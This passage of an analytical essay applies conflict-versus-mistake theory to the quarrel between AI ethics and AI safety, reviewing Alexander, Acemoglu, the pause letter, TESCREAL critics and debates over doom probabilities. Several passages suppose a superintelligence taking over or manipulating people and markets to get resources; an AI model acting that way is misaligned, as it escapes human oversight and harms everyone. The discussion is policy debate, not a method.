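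He then proposed a different distinction, writing that everyone knows special interests exist, but mistake theorists look for ways around political conflicts while conflict theorists just want to win them. His examples of such ways were religious freedom, free speech, federalism and reliance on scientific consensus. He counted public choice theorists as mistake theorists because they try to design the rules of political conflict rather than win under them.

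This is clearer, but it makes the rules sound more neutral than they are. A court case is a much better way to settle a conflict than a war, but the parties are still in conflict, and they may fight over who appoints the judges. Federalism suits two regions that merely want to live differently, but not someone who thinks the other region is abusing people. A person who would lose under a proposed set of rules can understand them and still reject them.

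Another Marxist reader, Nootropic Cormorant, worried that people who suspect an opponent of being a conflict theorist may decide that discussing the facts is pointless, and then behave like conflict theorists themselves. Alexander's own prediction of how conflict theorists would respond shows that the worry was reasonable.

### Interests and sincerity

A commenter called Butlerian reduced the contrast between conflict and mistake theory to whether you believe there are shills in the present discussion. In this view, people who don't will argue in good faith and stay open to persuasion, while those who do will look for flaws and refuse to change their minds. Marxists could therefore talk like mistake theorists among themselves and like conflict theorists among capitalists.

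Alexander replied that, apart from public relations people and lobbyists, he almost never thinks anyone is a shill in the strong sense of not believing their own arguments. If a think tank publishes a biased paper, he assumes that the think tank hired someone who already agreed with it. He offered himself as a counterexample to crude theories of self-interest. The biggest threat to his income as a psychiatrist was any weakening of doctors' monopoly on their work, yet he had consistently argued for letting psychologists prescribe drugs. He also wondered whether interests influencing people through sincere bias is just mistake theory, since someone could correct the bias.

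Interests can explain the course of a dispute even when everyone in it is honest. Suppose ten economists disagree about a tax, and a think tank hires the one whose view suits its donors. He is sincere, but the public hears his view rather than another economist's because of the donors' money. Changing his mind would achieve little, because the think tank would hire someone else.

Years later, in *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, Alexander attacked a narrower version of the theory, the belief that political disagreements come from material conflict. On this view, rich people support capitalism because they correctly believe that it is good for the rich. His theoretical objection is the free-rider problem. Suppose a tax cut would save a rich man $50,000 a year. Counting only one year's savings, donating $1,000 to support the cut makes selfish sense only if it raises the chance of the cut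 by at least 1,000/50,000, or two percentage points. If a million other rich people already support the cut, his donation won't raise the chance that much, so he has no selfish reason to make it.

Alexander also gives evidence that self-interest is a weak political motive. He estimates that the Trump administration's 2017 cap on a tax deduction cost the average member of the "coastal elite" about 5% of their salary. These people are influential in the Democratic Party, but the Democrats kept the cap during their next four years in power, and hardly anyone protested. By contrast, people feel very strongly about vaccines, although a parent who is wrong about them gains nothing. Alexander concludes that people mostly support positions that make them feel good about themselves and their group.

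This is a good argument about voters, but it is much weaker for large organisations. A firm that stood to gain $1 billion from a law could sensibly spend $1 million to raise the law's chances by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Alexander makes an exception for people powerful enough to change the outcome alone, which matters for the later use of conflict theory on AI companies. His definition also leaves out hard conflict theory, since people who disagree about traditional cultures may have no money at stake. His psychological explanation is itself partly a conflict theory, because he describes the rich and the poor as both trying to award themselves the trophy for best social class, which only one of them can have.

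### Causes, people and advice

People use "conflict theory" and "mistake theory" in at least three ways: to explain why a particular dispute exists, to describe the people in it, and to say what someone should do about it. Alexander's original post did not separate these uses, as though anyone who traced a dispute to opposed interests would also distrust experts and prefer protest to debate.

In the September 2026 quarrel, Johnston claimed that industry insiders promoted the backlash against Coxon. This was a claim about a cause of the backlash. He could believe it without habitually blaming disputes on people's interests, and his readers could accept it and still answer the insiders with evidence. A comment on *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* similarly separates how to judge people who oppose your goals from how to plan around them.

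Several readers whom Alexander quoted combined a conflict theorist's account of the cause with a mistake theorist's advice. One said that even if Alexander were a shill for the elites, the first priority would be to prove him wrong on technical grounds, because otherwise people would go on believing him. John Schilling accepted that interest groups pursue selfish goals at other people's expense, but argued that they make a mistake if they fight instead of negotiating, because the balance of power between them usually leaves a fairly narrow range of plausible deals. The reverse is also possible. A health minister may think that parents refuse vaccines purely out of error, yet give up on persuading them and make vaccination compulsory.

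The best evidence about the people who hold each theory comes from *SSC Survey Data On Models Of Political Conflict* (2018), which Alexander posted two days after the original essay. His annual reader survey had asked whether intellectual or moral failure does more to explain why some people are wrong about politics. About 80% of his readers chose intellectual failure, compared with 60% of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Among readers, libertarians chose it most often, at 87%, compared with 81% of liberals. The alt-right and Marxists chose it least often, at 65% and 62%, which fits no_bear_so_low's observation that communists and the alt-right are alike in their distrust.

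Even so, most of the Marxists gave the mistake theorist's answer. When Alexander combined several questions into a scale from 0 (most mistake theorist) to 1 (most conflict theorist), Marxists averaged 0.54 and liberals 0.26. The difference is real, but it is one of degree. Personal traits predicted very little. Readers who considered themselves more moral leaned towards conflict theory, as did poorer readers, but the correlations were only 0.12 (about 1.4% of the variation) and 0.06.

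The survey's main question also measured blame, which is different from belief in opposed interests. A commenter called dansimonicouldbewrong thought that politics is inevitably a contest between coalitions of interest groups, but not that one coalition was righteous and another evil. He compared democracy to capitalism, where people's self-interest can be put to use without being condemned. Someone with his view had no sensible way to answer the question. The question also couldn't identify people who switch between the two theories depending on whom they disagree with. Another of Alexander's readers, bosun_of_industry, thought it common to treat disagreements inside one's own group as mistakes and disagreements with outsiders as conflicts.

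Separating causes, people and advice also helps with the later question of whether AI ethics and AI safety disagree because of mistakes or differing interests, since knowing the cause would not settle how either camp should treat the other.

### The defence of conflict theory

*Some Remarks on the Nature of Political Conflict*, another reply, mentions five months of discussion among rationalists after Alexander's post. Ngo (2018) made the main defence of conflict theory in February 2018, in *In defence of conflict theory*. He disagreed that it was less helpful overall than mistake theory. His central argument is that people can be mistake theorists only "after the conflict theorists have done most of the hard work", as quoted in *Is utilitarianism the result of a Conflict Theory singularity?*

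The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* suggests, for example, that designing a more rational tax code may now do more good than campaigning to tax the rich. But progressive taxation arguably exists only because of such campaigns. The largest gains may come from defeating people who benefit from the status quo, and those people already understand the situation well enough.

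Ngo applied the same reasoning to factory farming in a discussion with his readers. A conflict theorist would say that few politicians will risk their careers for an unpopular cause, and that the meat industry has bought some of them. Teaching politicians ethics is therefore less useful than building enough public support to make them switch sides, as they did on gay marriage. One difficulty is that campaigners still have to persuade the public that farm animals matter. Another is that movements often gain power by ignoring inconvenient facts, and once they win, their errors can become official doctrine. Ngo tentatively replied that society can tolerate such errors as long as new movements can arise to correct them.

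*Is utilitarianism the result of a Conflict Theory singularity?* turns this into a division of labour. Conflict theory is used to enlarge the group whose welfare counts, for example by including slaves or women, and mistake theory is then used to work out how to do the most good for that group. One commenter liked the ideas but said that forcing them into two categories had "somewhat shackled" them. The scheme fits the abolition of slavery fairly well, since lack of information wasn't what kept slaveholders from freeing people. But conflicts can also shrink the group, as when a faction takes power and strips a minority of its rights. Conflict theorists deserve credit for a great deal in history, but that doesn't show that the next problem needs a fight. The Forum entry notes that mistake theorists might say conflict theory is badly equipped to determine whether it does.

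### One dispute, both theories

In April 2020 the LessWrong user Nisan (2020) restated the contrast in terms of bargaining in *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games*. Suppose two players, Ann and Ben, are in a situation worth 1 to each of them, written (1,1). Together they could move to (4,2), which Ann prefers, or to (2,4), which Ben prefers. Both gain from either move, so staying at (1,1) is a mistake. But no further information will change which move each prefers, so the same dispute also contains a conflict over which one to make.

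The outcomes (4,2) and (2,4) are Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither player can do better without making the other worse off. The set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. Nisan describes each outcome by its surplus, meaning how close it is to the frontier, and its allocation, meaning how far it favours one player. A player can propose to agree on maximising the surplus first and discuss the allocation later, which Nisan provocatively calls mistake theory. Or a player can insist on settling the allocation first, which Nisan calls conflict theory. A player's choice may depend more on their bargaining position than on their view of the world.

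Suppose Ann will have the upper hand once they leave (1,1). She will want to stop wasting value immediately and discuss the division afterwards, when she can get (4,2). Ben should then consider refusing to move until she agrees to (2,4). If he accepts her plan he gets 2. If he holds out, he gets 4 if she gives in, which has probability *p*, and 1 if she doesn't. Holding out is better for him when

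4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 2, so when *p* > 1/3.

If Ann can hold out too, her calculation is the same. When each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will give in, both hold out, and they stay at (1,1). They misjudged each other's stubbornness, but both already understood the benefits of cooperation, so an outsider who explains those benefits tells them nothing new.

They could instead toss a coin, which would give each of them 3 on average. Alexander had this kind of procedure in mind when he wrote about avoiding conflicts. The coin toss would be better for both players than (1,1), but Ann may still refuse if she expects to get 4 without it.

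Nisan admits that the model is unfair to mistake theorists, because it leaves out educating decision-makers and building institutions. In the model, Ann and Ben also both know what each outcome is worth, whereas people in real disputes often disagree about this. If Ben thought Ann's plan would lead to (4,0), he would have good reason to resist it, and evidence that it leads to (4,2) might change his mind.

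A reviewer of the post also found it confusing to define the theories by what the players discuss first, because someone who expects a fight over the division will plan for it from the start. The reviewer preferred to ask which issue a person thinks is more important. People will lean towards mistake theory if they think everyone could gain a lot, and towards conflict theory if they think most available outcomes are already close to the frontier. This is partly a factual disagreement, so evidence could help settle it.

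The comments on Nisan's post discuss San Francisco's Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2020 to limit new office space in proportion to the amount of new affordable housing. Supporters of affordable housing wanted to lock in a favourable allocation before the offices went up. A critic replied that the measure would stop office construction, and with it the fees that were a major source of money for affordable housing, so the city would get little of either. He thought existing homeowners wanted this outcome because scarcity makes them richer. A comment in the same exchange applies conflict theory to the homeowners and mistake theory to the left-wing activists who voted with them.

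## The split between AI ethics and AI safety, 2021 to 2023

In a July 2021 article for The Washington Post, the economist Daron Acemoglu listed eminent people who had warned about a superintelligence running amok, including Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He agreed that we should be afraid, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He argued that existing systems were already displacing workers, distorting democratic debate and helping the Chinese government monitor the Uyghurs. He concluded that people should recognise these harms "and stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

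Alexander replied on his blog with *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). His main complaint was that AI's present harms are no reason to stop worrying about superintelligence. Nobody argues that because climate change is causing wildfires now, we needn't worry about famine in 2100. Acemoglu had given no reason to think superintelligence was impossible, distant or harmless.

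Alexander also thought the present harms were less certain than Acemoglu suggested. Acemoglu had cited a paper he co-wrote as showing that firms which adopt 1% more AI hire about 1% fewer people. The paper did find that workplaces exposed to AI reduced hiring for non-AI jobs, but it found no discernible effect on jobs or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander agreed about surveillance, though he noted that electricity also helps governments run prison camps. He thought superintelligence was a different kind of problem because it would be a new actor with its own aims, whereas electricity only helps people pursue theirs.

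Some readers offered a better argument for Acemoglu's position. They said that public interest in AI is limited, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for unemployment or autonomous weapons. Alexander answered them the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021). He pointed out that people don't reason this way about other causes. For example, nobody writes that we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead. Borrowing terms from economics, he called two worries complements if concern about one raises concern about the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. Worries about brutality and faked evidence are probably complements, since both make people trust the police less.

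Alexander did remember one exception, a writer who wanted money moved from research into curing disabilities to social support for disabled people. That makes sense if a single funder has a budget for disability, but Alexander argued that AI had no such funder. The money for long-term AI research came from Musk and from organisations such as the Long-Term Future Fund. If the fund gave up on AI, it would probably spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

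This was a good answer about donations in 2021. It is less convincing about anything with a fixed capacity, such as a regulator's staff or a summit's agenda, where time spent on one subject leaves less for the others.

### The distraction argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts, without attributing all of it to any one person. Their version runs roughly as follows:

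1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

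The argument is valid, so it succeeds if its premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They particularly doubt the causal claims. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the alarm. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", although they accept that there may be some trade-offs.

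One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter that provoked many of these complaints. An AI ethics scholar would want to know this, though it doesn't make the reasoning any worse.

Their reconstruction is also easier to refute than it should be. Premise 1 joins four effects with "and", so disproving any one of them disproves the premise, whereas someone who makes the distraction argument needs only one real effect. And the conclusion is only that a distraction exists. To reach Acemoglu's advice, one needs something more like this:

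1. Attention and money for the harms of AI are limited.
2. Talk of existential risk takes some that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. That attention and money would do more good if they went to present harms.
4. So people should talk less about existential risk.

Premise 2 is a causal claim that researchers can test. Judging premise 3 requires some estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is why Häggström treats the reality of the risk as the core issue. If Whittaker is right that it is a ghost story, almost any other use of the attention would be better. But a serious risk would justify diverting attention from other problems, so critics who call it a distraction without showing that it isn't serious are assuming what they have to prove.

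### The pause letter and its critics

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted laboratories and outside experts to use that time to agree on safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the pause could not happen quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

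The institute tried to appeal to both camps. Its letter asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and also whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. The first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, next to *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The signatories included Häggström and MIRI's Nate Soares as well as Marcus and Acemoglu.

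Acemoglu hadn't necessarily changed his mind, since the letter was partly about jobs and democracy. In August 2024 he still thought the debate focused too much on superintelligence, but he had a better argument, which he made in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Oman Observer, 2024). Suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a superintelligence that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, arrives in 2040. In 2039 AI systems will already be extremely capable, and some company will control them. It could use them to destroy democracy, or could damage democracy just by enriching itself. So the danger would arrive before AGI did, and making AGI safe wouldn't remove it. This is a good reason to care about who controls AI in 2039, but not a reason to worry less about 2040, when the company might also lose control of its systems.

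The best-known reply to the letter came on 31 March from four researchers who had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, among them Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) supported several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" of AI, and listed three: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

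This is only partly right. The letter doesn't discuss the exploitation of workers or the theft of data. It does address synthetic media, through the watermarking proposal that Gebru and colleagues had just praised. It also addresses power by warning against leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase they quote with approval.

Their deeper objection was that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software sound like an agent, when the people who build it are accountable for its effects. They rejected the letter's advice to give society time to adapt, because they saw the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants at automated borders, artists, gig workers, and workers with post-traumatic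 stress from filtering the output of AI systems.

One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI" (the institute). The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It said that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". This is a reasonable answer to the charge of not caring, but it doesn't address the complaint about who has a say. The institute explained that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several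 AI-focused NGOs, and that the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and colleagues had called the institute "longtermist". Longtermists hold that how our actions affect the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics. In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, placed longtermism in a larger group of beliefs they called TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping hopes of using technology to transcend human biology, create superhuman intelligence and settle space. Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky, and effective altruism is a movement to work out how to do the most good. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation between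 Gebru and Torres, Torres says they needed an acronym because people like Bostrom had ties to almost everything on the list.

Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics through transhumanism, which eugenicists developed. They argue that the movement behind this goal uses the language of safety to "evade accountability", according to the summary of their paper in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Torres says that accelerationists and "doomers" want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. In their view, AI safety helped to create the AI companies and so is not an ally against them. Gebru's best evidence is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with hundreds of millions of dollars from donors in the effective altruism movement.

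In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan grants that the concept has some basis. Just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on voting and free speech, an outsider would notice that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect AI to shape the future and intelligence to spread to the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

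Shackel's attack on postmodernism has the same problem. A common label is weak evidence of a shared doctrine even when people choose the label themselves, and critics invented this one. The eugenics argument has a further weakness, because an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Proof that every early transhumanist was a eugenicist would not show whether engineers can control a superintelligence. The history is more relevant to whether we should trust the movement's institutions with power, which is mostly what Gebru is asking.

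### Shared aims, different estimates

A mistake theorist would say that the two camps want the same thing and disagree about the facts. Brennan says nearly this, writing that the "real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about factual matters". People who think AI might drive us extinct in 30 years worry more about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change. Häggström also says that AI ethics and AI safety share the goal of making AI benefit society and human welfare.

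People with the same values can have different priorities just because they disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two people value all 8 billion living humans equally. One thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, or 800 million expected deaths, so for her hardly anything else about AI matters as much. The other thinks the chance is one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths, and he may reasonably care more about surveillance and unemployment.

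A mistake theorist has a harder time explaining why the disagreement persists. Häggström thinks that AI ethicists who reject existential risk rarely give arguments, and that the arguments they do give tend to fail under scrutiny, so he looks for psychological explanations. Speakers who routinely open their talks with a joke about the *Terminator* films may come to believe that AI safety is silly. People who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a risk that would kill everyone equally. Longtermist talk of people living millions of years from now may also have made the danger seem less urgent, and Häggström takes some of the blame for that.

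Häggström calls this the most speculative part of his essay. Alexander apologised in 2018 for doing something similar, treating people with a different view of politics as though they had simply failed to understand his own.

### Power, in the words of AI ethics scholars

Gebru, Bender and their colleagues mostly describe the quarrel as one about money, authority, whose suffering counts and who profits, rather than as a disagreement over a probability.

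Gebru says that people with these beliefs were once a fringe she could avoid, but are now "at the forefront of all of the funding" and are preventing her from doing her job. Alexander answered a different complaint in 2021, when he argued that the money would never have gone to AI ethics anyway. Gebru objects to what the money pays for, because it built companies whose products she then has to deal with.

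Gebru and colleagues objected to academics as well as executives making the decisions, because they considered many of the academics financially beholden to Silicon Valley. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people don't have. Bender similarly expects AI to harm elites only after it has harmed everybody else.

Gebru calls the movement a secular religion that suits billionaires. "You're not telling them that they shouldn't be billionaires," she says in Truthdig's transcript. Instead, the movement tells them that saving humanity requires their intellect and money. Her example is Musk, who can regard racial discrimination in his factory as a small concern next to the fate of the species. Acemoglu likewise thinks talk of superintelligence is partly hype, which helps the industry attract talent and investment.

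Someone could accept nearly all of this and still put the risk of extinction at 10%. In fact, the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters who controls it.

None of these scholars calls this conflict theory, and Alexander uses neither of his own labels in his replies to Acemoglu. Häggström comes closest when he describes AI ethicists who see every social issue as a conflict between groups, but he doesn't use Alexander's term either. "Conflict theorist" for Gebru and "mistake theorist" for Brennan are therefore labels they did not choose. The first also fits Gebru imperfectly, because Alexander's conflict theorists see little point in debate, while she and her colleagues published a reasoned statement with specific proposals for regulation.

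### Was there a schism?

Bender objected to talk of a split in a July 2023 post titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) cites the post in its survey of the quarrel. A schism divides a group that used to be united, and the paper's account of the two fields gives her some support. AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety grew out of mid-century problems of control theory and a community that formed around existential risk. In many cases the two groups had barely interacted.

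The two sides had cooperated to some extent. Alexander recalls a conference at Asilomar in California where leading people from both sides drew up a joint agenda. But few people would take that as evidence that they were once a single group, as the word "split" suggests. The word also implies that reconciliation would restore something. By Bristow and colleagues' account, Bender thinks the other camp's ideas have no value, in which case reconciliation would have nothing to restore.

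Häggström expected demands for silence to come about equally often from each side, but found that they came "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics. In the other direction, he found a snide remark by Yudkowsky and a statement by Hinton that replacement by digital intelligence is a more serious threat than bias. He says that people in AI safety almost never express annoyance to him at the actual work of AI ethicists. However, he didn't count anything systematically, and he says that his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, so people may tell him what they expect him to like.

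An AI ethics scholar could answer that a group with money and access to governments doesn't need to ask anyone to be quiet. Bristow and colleagues, who take neither side, report that people in AI ethics see AI safety as better organised and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, and feel that its warnings in effect "hijack" the conversation. People can also show contempt without asking for silence. People in AI safety have called bias and similar problems "pet issues", and Gebru, who says that Google fired her over her concerns about language models, recalls Hinton saying on CNN that those concerns were minuscule compared with his. Alexander himself admitted in 2021 that he tends to "put down" much research on the risks of narrow AI, though he called this his "personal bad opinions only".

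This is a strong reply to the suggestion that AI ethicists are simply more hostile people, but it doesn't support the distraction argument. Being the weaker party explains why someone complains about losing attention, but it doesn't show that they have lost any.

### Fact, value, interest and trust

The clearest factual disagreement is over whether a rogue AI could kill everyone. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts that this is not impossible but calls it "an unlikely prospect". According to Swoboda and colleagues, part of the case is that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, so it would have good reason to keep us alive until machines ran the whole economy. They reply that it could probably manipulate people or markets to get what it needed. Evidence about what AI systems can do is relevant to both arguments.

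The two sides' values differ partly over how much future people count. Torres objects that Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the last century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" encourages people to trivialise anything short of extinction. Brennan replies that we already count future people when we pay more for petrol to slow climate change. The two sides also differ over how to treat the living. Bristow and colleagues think AI safety mostly tries to protect the greatest number, whereas AI ethics gives priority to the worst off.

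Brennan is right that these values make little difference if AI may well kill everyone within 30 years, since even people who care only about the living would want to prevent it. They matter far more when the probability is tiny. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10^52 lives, which outweighs anything that could happen to the 8 billion people alive now. Brennan says that longtermists regard such arguments as paradoxes and look for ways out of them, but Torres's worry is understandable given the arithmetic.

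Musk had a business interest in the pause he called for. He signed a letter asking for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 when he had no such model, and then launched his own AI company. Gebru exaggerates when she says he announced it the next day, since he announced xAI that July, but a pause would still have given him time to catch up. He may also have been sincere, as he had been warning about AI for years. People in AI ethics can have business interests too. Mitchell works for Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts openly available models and could lose business under strict controls.

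Trust is a separate matter, because people may distrust someone who has nothing to gain. Torres argues that even AI safety researchers who want to slow AI down will join the accelerationists once they think they have solved alignment. Nothing they say now could disprove that. The distrust is mutual, and Häggström documents one reason for it. Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton's comparison without the end of his sentence, where he said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". A reader of the shortened version would think that Hinton didn't care about these harms.

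The four kinds of disagreement reinforce each other. Bristow and colleagues observe that people's estimates of the danger affect whether they believe that those who warn about it are acting in good faith. If you think a rogue superintelligence is a fantasy, and an intelligent executive says he is afraid of one, you will naturally wonder what he stands to gain. Once you decide he has an ulterior motive, you will discount any evidence he offers. A disagreement that began over a probability can then look like a pure conflict of interest, and new evidence may no longer settle it.

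### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think the picture of two camps is largely a stereotype. People disagree about whether intelligence is measurable, whether companies should release powerful models openly, and how much control anyone has over the direction of technology, among other things, and their answers don't divide them into two groups. Accelerationists, security professionals and people outside the rich countries fit neither camp. The two stereotyped groups also agree that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same rules.

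Acemoglu's views fit neither the AI ethics camp nor the AI safety camp. He told people to forget about superintelligence, signed the pause letter, and continued to argue that the real question is who controls AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* that in August 2026 Acemoglu also said anyone who still thinks AI is a "stochastic parrot" must have their head in the sand.

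Bristow and colleagues ask each side for a concession. They want critics to separate the idea of AI safety from the version that Gebru and Torres attack, so that someone can reject a duty to colonise space and still want to keep AI under control. They want people who talk about existential risk to recognise that such talk can help companies attract publicity, recruits and investment, even when the speaker is sincere. They also recommend being a "surprising validator", someone who says publicly when the other side is right. A serious limitation of their survey is that they withheld some of their references to avoid inflaming the quarrel, so readers can't check all the grievances they report. Their belief that only a minority opposes reconciliation is also not based on a count.

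If the camps overlap this much, their worries may well be complements, as Alexander suggested in 2021. Häggström shows how both sides could misread the result. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on the harms of AI, 80 on ethics and 20 on safety, and a letter about extinction raises safety to 60. If the total stays at 100, ethics drops to 40. If the letter raises the total to 150, ethics gets 90, but its share falls from 80% to 60%. An AI ethics scholar can then truthfully say that safety is taking over, and an AI safety researcher can truthfully reply that ethics has gained ten hours. The preliminary studies Häggström cites point towards a growing total, though he doesn't consider them conclusive.

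Whether the worries are complements also depends on which remedies people want. In December 2022, when users were tricking ChatGPT into producing racist slurs and drug recipes, Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it had the same problem, because the leading companies couldn't control their systems. Research on control would help both groups, as would the disclosure rules Gebru and colleagues proposed. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that removing biased material from training data may do nothing about existential risk. A six-month pause on new models would not have helped the workers filtering the output of existing ones.

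## Charges against claims of doom, 2023 to 2025

In *AI Doomerism in 1879*, Gross (2025) reprinted a chapter by the novelist George Eliot in which a man worries that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves and then supersede humanity. His friend calls the idea absurd. Gross was surprised by how well the chapter anticipated today's fears about AI.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in the comments that if a Victorian novelist could foresee the worry, technical facts about modern AI probably aren't what persuades people that doom is coming. One reader replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, yet the Wright brothers' confidence could still have depended on it. Barnett answered that this was a point about what is possible, while he was asking why people think doom is probable. When another reader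 found it "pretty compelling" that building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous, Barnett made the motte-and-bailey charge explicit. He wrote that the motte is that advanced AI "could be risky or dangerous", which he did not dispute, and the bailey is that doom is "likely rather than merely possible".

This is the most common motte-and-bailey charge against AI safety, and Barnett is right that the two claims need very different amounts of evidence. He imagines someone who puts the chance of doom at 5% based on abstract reasoning available in the nineteenth century, then at 95% after seeing modern AI. In odds, that is a move from 1:19 to 19:1, so the modern evidence would have to be 361 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Moving from 5% to 10% takes evidence only about twice as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't.

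But the charge doesn't fit the people he was arguing with, because the second of the four conditions requires both claims to come from the same person or a shared doctrine. In the comments on *AI Doomerism in 1879*, the reader who argued with Barnett at greatest length thought that ideas available in 1879 could justify an estimate above 5%, but not above 50%. This reader's own estimate was below 50%, though they were still very concerned, so they hadn't made the bold claim and couldn't be retreating from it.

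That reader also asked Barnett for specific people and statements. Barnett later cited the announcement of a forthcoming book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict disaster from "anything remotely like current techniques". They make this bold claim without hedging, but Barnett gave no example of them retreating from it. The label "AI safety" doesn't show that his opponents share their doctrine, either. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes how people with "concerns smaller than human extinction" adopted the name after those who fear extinction had used it for themselves.

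Barnett's charge fits the argument better than it fits the people making it. He had asked what convinces those who think doom is likely, and several replies explained instead why doom is worth worrying about. That is a different question, even if nobody in the thread was defending a bailey.

One commenter did answer his question, by separating the chance of doom from the chance of doom if AGI comes soon. The commenter argued that modern evidence may mainly affect how soon people expect AGI. Suppose someone has always thought, on abstract grounds, that AGI built in the near future would bring doom with 90% probability. If rising benchmark scores move their chance of AGI coming soon from 10% to 70%, their chance of doom soon goes from 9% to 63%. They have gone from "possible" to "likely" without any technical argument about how AI systems form goals. Barnett objected that a person who always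 expected AGI eventually should not become more pessimistic merely because it is closer. That is true of the chance that doom ever happens, unless an early arrival leaves less time to prepare, but not of the chance that it happens soon.

### What counts as doom, and as a goal

In *Levels of Doom* (2025), Vladimir Nesov charges that people who fear extinction (the bailey) defend claims about existential risk (the motte). His charge is about outcomes rather than probabilities. He finds Yudkowsky's arguments "highly convincing" and thinks they suggest that disempowerment or worse is nearly inevitable. But he would prefer that campaigners against extinction talk only about extinction, because the broader category of existential risk may not even persuade people.

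Nesov quotes nobody, so his charge is a warning about a possible move. It also fits poorly with Shackel's requirement that the motte be unwanted. Most people who worry about existential risk want to prevent permanent disempowerment, and the standard definition of the term explicitly includes it. Someone would be guilty of motte-and-bailey if they predicted extinction, heard the objection that machines might have no reason to kill everyone, replied that losing control would be catastrophic too, and then went on predicting extinction.

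Whether a doom claim is true can depend on whether "doom" means existential catastrophe or extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that AI takes over, and a 45% chance that it would then kill everyone. They think existential catastrophe is likely, but that the chance of extinction by this route is only about 32%. If they say "doom is likely", they describe their view accurately to readers who take doom to mean existential catastrophe, but mislead those who take it to mean extinction.

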